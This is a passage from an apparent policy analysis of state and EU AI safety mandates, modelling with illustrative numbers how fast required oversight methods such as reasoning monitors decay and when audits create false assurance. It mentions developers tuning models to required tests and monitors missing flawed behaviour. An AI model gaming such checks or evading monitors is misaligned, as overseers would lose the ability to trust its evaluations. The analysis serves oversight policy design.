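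However, most people won't see the full report. The developer publishes a high-level summary and a copy redacted to protect trade secrets or security. It decides what to redact, though it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can. State officials also receive a redacted copy, and DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly entitles them to the full one.

### Whether people relax after a pass

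The mechanism depends on people changing their behaviour after an AI system passes a check, and there is little evidence that they do. Cooley tells developers that outside verification "increases confidence in model safety and security" among regulators, customers, investors and the public, but it lists this as a benefit for its clients and cites no measurement. If Cooley is right about confidence and NYU Stern is right about what the audit covers, people will become more confident about something the auditor never examined.

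DLA Piper is more cautious, saying it remains to be seen whether the published reports will affect companies that sell or buy tools built on the audited models. None of these analyses of the Illinois law cites a study of what users, buyers or officials do after an AI system passes an audit. The Illinois audits can't supply such evidence before 2028.

Officials enforcing New York City's hiring law missed most of the potential problems at companies that apparently all had published audits. This may be because they trusted the audits, but having too few staff could also explain it.

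The car and credit cases don't fill the gap either. They show that laws and taxes kept using a required number after it had become badly wrong. But a tax formula applies the official figure automatically, whereas a hospital's engineers may notice that a model writes bad code even if its audit found no problem.

An audit can also reduce trust. Cooley warns that reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing weaknesses in a company's controls, and any material deviations they disclose might make customers more careful. Developers already publish favourable safety results voluntarily, and customers may rely on them, so only the trust that the mandate adds should count against it.

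Researchers could test for false assurance with a small experiment. They could give two groups of software buyers the same model, show only one group an audit summary, and count how many errors each group catches in the model's code. If the group that saw the summary caught noticeably fewer, that would directly support the concern.

### Stating what a pass leaves out

Supporters of weak checks can reasonably reply that a regulator can require the limits of a pass to appear next to the pass. An Illinois summary could begin by stating that the auditor checked whether the company followed its plan, but did not test the model or judge whether the plan was adequate. It could also give the date of each test and the latest estimate of what that test catches. In the worked example, telling customers the true risk cut the harm from 18.8 to 9.8, which was just enough to make the decayed test better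 than none.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the Illinois emergency agency could publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, and that guidance could include a standard statement of limits. Developers sometimes add such warnings voluntarily, as OpenAI did a few days after its report on Astra.

A warning about a check's limits helps only if the people who act on a pass, or who write rules that rely on it, take the warning into account. Credit rating agencies had long described their ratings as opinions, not as advice to buy, but bank rules still treated the ratings as permission.

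Tietge and colleagues recommended a stronger remedy for cars, which was to change the fuel label to match average use on the road. The United States already published adjusted figures. Buyers then don't need to read a warning or work out a discount. This correction requires knowing actual fuel use, which a car's fuel meter measures. No comparable instrument measures an AI model's hidden flaws, and incident reports include only the flaws that somebody noticed.

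Auditors could rerun last year's stored transcripts through this year's best monitor and publish how many cases the required method missed. The count would be too low, because the new monitor also misses some cases, but it would show readers roughly how reliable an old pass was. A rule requiring this count should also prohibit redacting it.

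## When the mandate comes out ahead: a worked calculation

As a required test weakens, it protects people less, any developer that relies on it instead of something better gives up more, and it deserves less of the trust people place in it. A short calculation can put these effects on one scale. The inputs are invented because nobody has measured most of them, so the calculation is only an illustration.

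### The calculation

Every quantity is a share of the harm AI models would do if nobody checked them. A net benefit of +0.09 means the mandate prevents 9% of that harm.

| Input | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| e | Share of harm that the required method prevents when it is new | 0.5 |
| H | The method's half-life | Varies |
| U | The update interval, after which officials switch to a method that again prevents e | Varies |
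| c | Share of the risk that comes from careful developers, who would use an up-to-date method of strength e without a law (the others would use none) | 0.6 |
| d | Fraction of the careful group that drops its own method for the required one | 0.2 |
| a | Harm from false assurance for each point the method has lost since it was new | 0.3 |

After a time t, the method prevents e × 2^(−t/H) of the harm. Its average over one update interval is

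m = e × (1 − 2^(−U/H)) ÷ ((U/H) × ln 2)

and the mandate's effect is

net benefit = (1 − c)m − cd(e − m) − a(e − m)

The first term is the gain from careless developers, who go from no oversight to m. The second is displacement, since careful developers who switch get m instead of e. The third is false assurance, assuming people keep trusting the method as if it were new.

If officials update the rule once per half-life, the method's effectiveness falls from 0.5 to 0.25 between updates and averages 0.36. Careless developers account for 40% of the risk, so the gain is 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144. Displacement subtracts 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.017 and false assurance subtracts 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.042, which leaves a net benefit of about 0.09.

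| Half-lives between updates (U/H) | Average strength (m) | Gain from careless developers | Displacement | False assurance | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.02 | +0.14 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 | +0.09 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.07 | +0.01 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.14 |

The mandate breaks even at about 2.2 half-lives. By then the method has lost more than three-quarters of its original strength, so a rule can become quite outdated before it does more harm than good.

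That tolerance depends on how much of the risk comes from careless developers. If careful developers account for 90% of the risk, the mandate breaks even at about 0.56 half-lives, so officials have to replace the method before it has lost a third of its strength.

If nobody drops a better method and nobody trusts the required one too much, d and a are both zero. The net benefit is then (1 − c)m, which is never negative. Even if methods go out of date, that alone does not make a mandate worse than no mandate. Opponents also have to show that displacement or false assurance is large, or that compliance costs too much.

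Supporters can also count what officials learn from running the mandate. If that learning prevented another 0.05 of the harm, the result at three half-lives would rise from −0.04 to +0.01. But officials might learn the same things from a duty to report and give access, which would then be worth the full +0.05 because it would not displace any method or issue any pass.

### Which side of break-even each mandate falls on

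The next table uses the same starting values, with half-lives and update intervals drawn from earlier evidence. The 4.5-month half-life is the longest of the rough estimates for a monitor that reads only a model's reasoning. Nobody has seen a monitor that reads both reasoning and actions lose half its strength, so its two-year half-life is an assumption.

| Required method and who updates it | Half-life | Update interval | U/H | Net benefit |
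|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-only monitor, agency at OSHA's average pace | 4.5 months | 93 months | 21 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning-only monitor, a new statute every year | 4.5 months | 12 months | 2.7 | −0.02 |
| Reasoning-only monitor, regulator's guidance twice a year | 4.5 months | 6 months | 1.3 | +0.06 |
| Monitor of reasoning and actions, agency at OSHA's pace under a deadline | 2 years | 55 months | 2.3 | About 0 |
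| Monitor of reasoning and actions, updates as often as the supercomputer limits | 2 years | 18 months | 0.75 | +0.11 |

A law that named a reasoning-only monitor would need an update about every ten months to break even, which is roughly how long the EU Code of Practice took to write. An agency working at OSHA's average pace would break even only with a method whose half-life was at least three and a half years.

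Other evidence about AI systems also ages quickly. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues, without measurements, that evidence which would stay valid for years in other fields may become obsolete in months or even weeks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), even the first International AI Safety Report, which has no legal force, came out in January 2025 and needed updates that October and November because AI advanced too fast for a yearly report.

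Plan mandates such as SB 53 mostly come out positive, because d and a are both close to zero when the developer chooses the method and nobody issues a pass. The benefit may be tiny, though. If careless developers wrote plans that prevented only a tenth of the harm, the law would be worth 0.4 × 0.1 = +0.04, or +0.01 if careful developers accounted for 90% of the risk.

The Illinois audit could bring false assurance back. With d at zero and a at 0.3, the mandate breaks even at an update interval of about 2.9 half-lives, where the interval is now the time a developer takes to improve its own plan. A developer that relied on a reasoning-only monitor would have to replace it about every 13 months to break even. The yearly audit would be a natural time to do this, but the auditor has no duty to check whether the method still works.

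The "state of the art" wording in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act can keep its net value positive without frequent revision. Duties to report, keep records and give evaluators access have no half-life, and nearly all of their value is regulatory capacity.

### Whether to wait for a better rule

Opponents of a weak law often suggest waiting until researchers know more. The economics of waiting goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considers a planner deciding whether to develop land when the development is irreversible and its future value is uncertain. The planner has a stronger case for postponing if they expect to learn more later. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

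Suppose a mandate is worth +1 in its first year, in arbitrary units. After that, the method is equally likely to last, which is worth +4, or to decay, which is worth −6. Officials will find out which within the first year.

- Pass a law now that nobody can repeal: 1 + ½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = 0.
- Wait a year, then pass the law only if the method lasts: ½ × 4 = 2.
- Pass the law now and repeal it if the method decays: 1 + ½ × 4 = 3.

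Waiting is better than a permanent law, but a law that officials can drop is better than waiting. Requiring the method with an expiry date can therefore be better than delaying the requirement.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. In the example, a government that had learned nothing after a year would face an average later value of −1, so it would never pass the law, and waiting would be worth 0, the same as the permanent law.

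The next question is whether officials can learn without a mandate. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil lies off the California coast, but biologists can study whether a forest contains medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down. Learning strengthens the argument for starting early only in the first case, and even then a little development may be enough.

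Researchers don't need a law to measure how fast a monitor decays, but legislators have to observe a real requirement to learn whether developers drop better methods or buyers become less careful after a system passes. They might learn most of that from one state's law. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, makes a similar distinction between piloting and waiting. Both keep the company's later choice open, but the company learns something from a pilot and builds no capability by waiting. A reporting duty is a legislature's closest equivalent to a pilot.

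Irreversible harm, by contrast, strengthens the case for acting early. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives the example of a $2 billion policy that prevents $2.5 billion of pollution damage. An ordinary cost-benefit test favours adopting it. But if the government can wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the damage proves severe, waiting is worth $87 million more than acting now, assuming the pollutant disappears at 2% a year. At 1%, more of the damage is permanent, and acting now is worth $162 million more than waiting.

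Developers' compliance costs and the difficulty of repealing a law favour delaying an AI mandate, while the risk of an irreversible disaster favours acting now. The economist Charles Sims writes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect environmental policy more than irreversible damage does. OSHA's frozen chemical limits suggest that difficulty in changing a rule can be a serious problem. But those limits did not have to prevent individual disasters on the scale that the state AI laws cover.

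Companies also keep deploying AI while legislators wait to regulate it, and some of that deployment may be hard to undo. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which a new technology may cause a disaster, after which some industries can't switch back. Society gradually becomes more confident in the technology if no disaster happens. In one example, they assume a 20% chance of a disaster and a 50% chance that each industry using the technology gets stuck with it. The best adoption path then takes about 40 years to reach every industry, and almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology also does more damage.

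Private companies move faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that temporarily barring the technology from the most dangerous industries can do better than leaving companies alone. They call the paper a first attempt and ask readers to interpret it with caution. They add that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse. An oversight method that works would therefore let people safely use more AI, a benefit the calculation omits.

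Joshua Gans is less willing to slow down. In *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, he argues that some harms, such as whether AI replaces workers, are hard to assess without real deployment. But he accepts that this learning is much less useful if society can't undo the deployment. His argument applies well to job losses but badly to the disasters covered by the state AI laws, because nobody wants to learn about those from experience.

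### If the worst harm comes before the first update

The calculation averages a method's strength over the whole interval, as if harm were equally likely at any time. If the danger grows with AI capabilities, it will be greatest near the end, when an old method is weakest.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a period in which AI goes from automating software work to surpassing the best human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. These figures are illustrative, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites forecasts whose medians for the length of this period range from 9 to 18 months. An agency that worked at OSHA's pace would still be writing its first update when the period ended.

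Suppose a mandate starts at the beginning of those 18 months, its method has a half-life of six months, and the remaining quarter of the danger is spread evenly over the first 15 months. We can then weight the method's strength by the danger at each moment.

| Updates | Average strength, all months equal | Average strength, weighted by danger | Net benefit, weighted by danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
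| Months 6 and 12 | 0.36 | 0.32 | +0.05 |
| Months 3, 9 and 15 | 0.38 | 0.41 | +0.13 |

Both schedules with updates have a six-month interval. The second does better because a new method arrives just as the danger rises. Since nobody will know in advance when the danger will rise, officials should update the method when new models arrive as well as at fixed dates. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) illustrates how this could work with a sample safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for an AI agent that writes code. The main claim is valid for three months, but any change to the model, its supporting software or its permissions triggers a new evaluation. Until the agent passes, it can propose code but not add it to the product.

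The risk of an early disaster also weakens the argument for waiting. In the earlier example, the permanent law was worth +1 in its first year, and waiting was better. If a serious chance of disaster in that year raised the law's first-year value above +3, the permanent law would be better than waiting, even with an equal chance of being harmful later.

A regulator that needs to act quickly might also choose a rule that names no technique. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan simulates a rule that fixes the shares of a developer's computing power that go to capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator must set these shares before it knows how well safety research works. In ten of the 13 cases, the fixed rule leaves the probability of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve. In the other three,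 safety research also makes models more capable, and in one of his main scenarios the gap reaches 5.9 points. In theory, such a rule stays useful over time, but officials would have to tell safety research from capability research, which Gan says is hard.

### Which facts matter most

The table starts from an update interval of two half-lives, where the net benefit is +0.01, and changes one input at a time. The ranges are guesses, so the order of facts with similar effects could easily change.

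| Fact | Range | Net benefit | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-lives between updates (U/H) | 0.5 to 8 | +0.14 to −0.14 | 0.27 |
| Share of risk from careful developers (c) | 0.3 to 0.9 | +0.11 to −0.08 | 0.19 |
| False assurance (a) | 0 to 0.6 | +0.08 to −0.06 | 0.14 |
| Displacement (d) | 0 to 0.5 | +0.04 to −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Capacity benefit | 0 to 0.05 | +0.01 to +0.06 | 0.05 |
| Initial strength (e) | 0.25 to 0.75 | +0.01 to +0.02 | 0.01 |

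A weaker method shrinks every term in the formula by the same proportion, so the method's initial strength, shown in the last row, changes the size of a mandate's benefit or harm but not whether it helps or harms. Initial strength matters more when the mandate has fixed costs or when careful developers have a much better method of their own. Much of the public argument is about initial strength, because critics of a mandate usually begin by listing the flaws of its method.

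*How fast methods decay and rules change.* Legislators can set the update interval themselves, and an agency's record shows whether it is likely to meet a deadline. To measure a method's half-life, evaluators could plant the same kinds of flaws in each new model's work and run the unchanged method on it. Developers could also state how long they expect their safety arguments to hold. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask for this estimate and the reasons for it, and that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

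To estimate what developers would do without the law, a regulator could ask each one which methods it uses before the duty takes effect, then weight each answer by the risk of that developer's models. Companies just below the law's threshold would also give some idea of what those above it would do without the duty. With perhaps a dozen companies, this would be more like a set of case studies than a statistical survey.

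The proposed experiment with software buyers would give a first estimate of false assurance, and insurance claims could later show whether customers with audited models suffer larger losses.

To measure displacement, the regulator could require developers to list the methods they stopped using in the year before and the year after the mandate, with the reasons. Developers that wanted a weaker law might exaggerate what they had dropped, so the regulator would need access to budgets and test records.

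### What the calculation leaves out

Some of the calculation's simplifications favour the mandate. The calculation assumes that every careless developer obeys. If only half did, the mandate would break even at about 1.2 half-lives instead of 2.2. It also leaves out the cost of compliance and any delay to useful products.

Developers may respond to better safety by moving faster. When Gan made safety research more productive in his model of competing labs, the labs sped up, which cancelled 26–34% of the reduction in risk. If careless developers lost 30% of their gain this way, the break-even point would fall to about 1.6 half-lives.

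A mandate can also shorten a method's half-life, because developers have more reason to tune their models to a test that the law requires. The gap between the official and real emissions of European cars grew faster after binding limits were introduced. If this effect cut a half-life from six months to four, the year between updates would span three half-lives instead of two, and the net benefit would fall from +0.01 to −0.04.

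Officials may also fail to find a new method as strong as the old one was when they adopted it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current risk management techniques as improving but insufficient, and says AI capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated. With one update per half-life, if careful developers' own method prevented 0.7 of the harm instead of 0.5, displacement would more than double and the net benefit would fall from +0.09 to +0.06.

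The calculation also omits factors that favour a mandate. It assumes that careful developers would stay careful without a law, but competition may weaken voluntary commitments, as it apparently did with Anthropic's pause pledge. If the careful group's share of the risk fell from 60% to 40%, a mandate with three half-lives between updates would go from −0.04 to +0.02. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows its research to the pace that would be best for all of them, the industry gets only 27% of the risk reduction it would get if a rule bound all three. A mandate that limited the race itself would therefore have a benefit that the formula doesn't count.

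The calculation also compares a single mandate only with having none, so it leaves out the possibility that a better rule is available now. It doesn't include the chance that a weak law leads to a stronger one or uses up the support a stronger one would need, or the loss if a federal law overrides stricter state rules.
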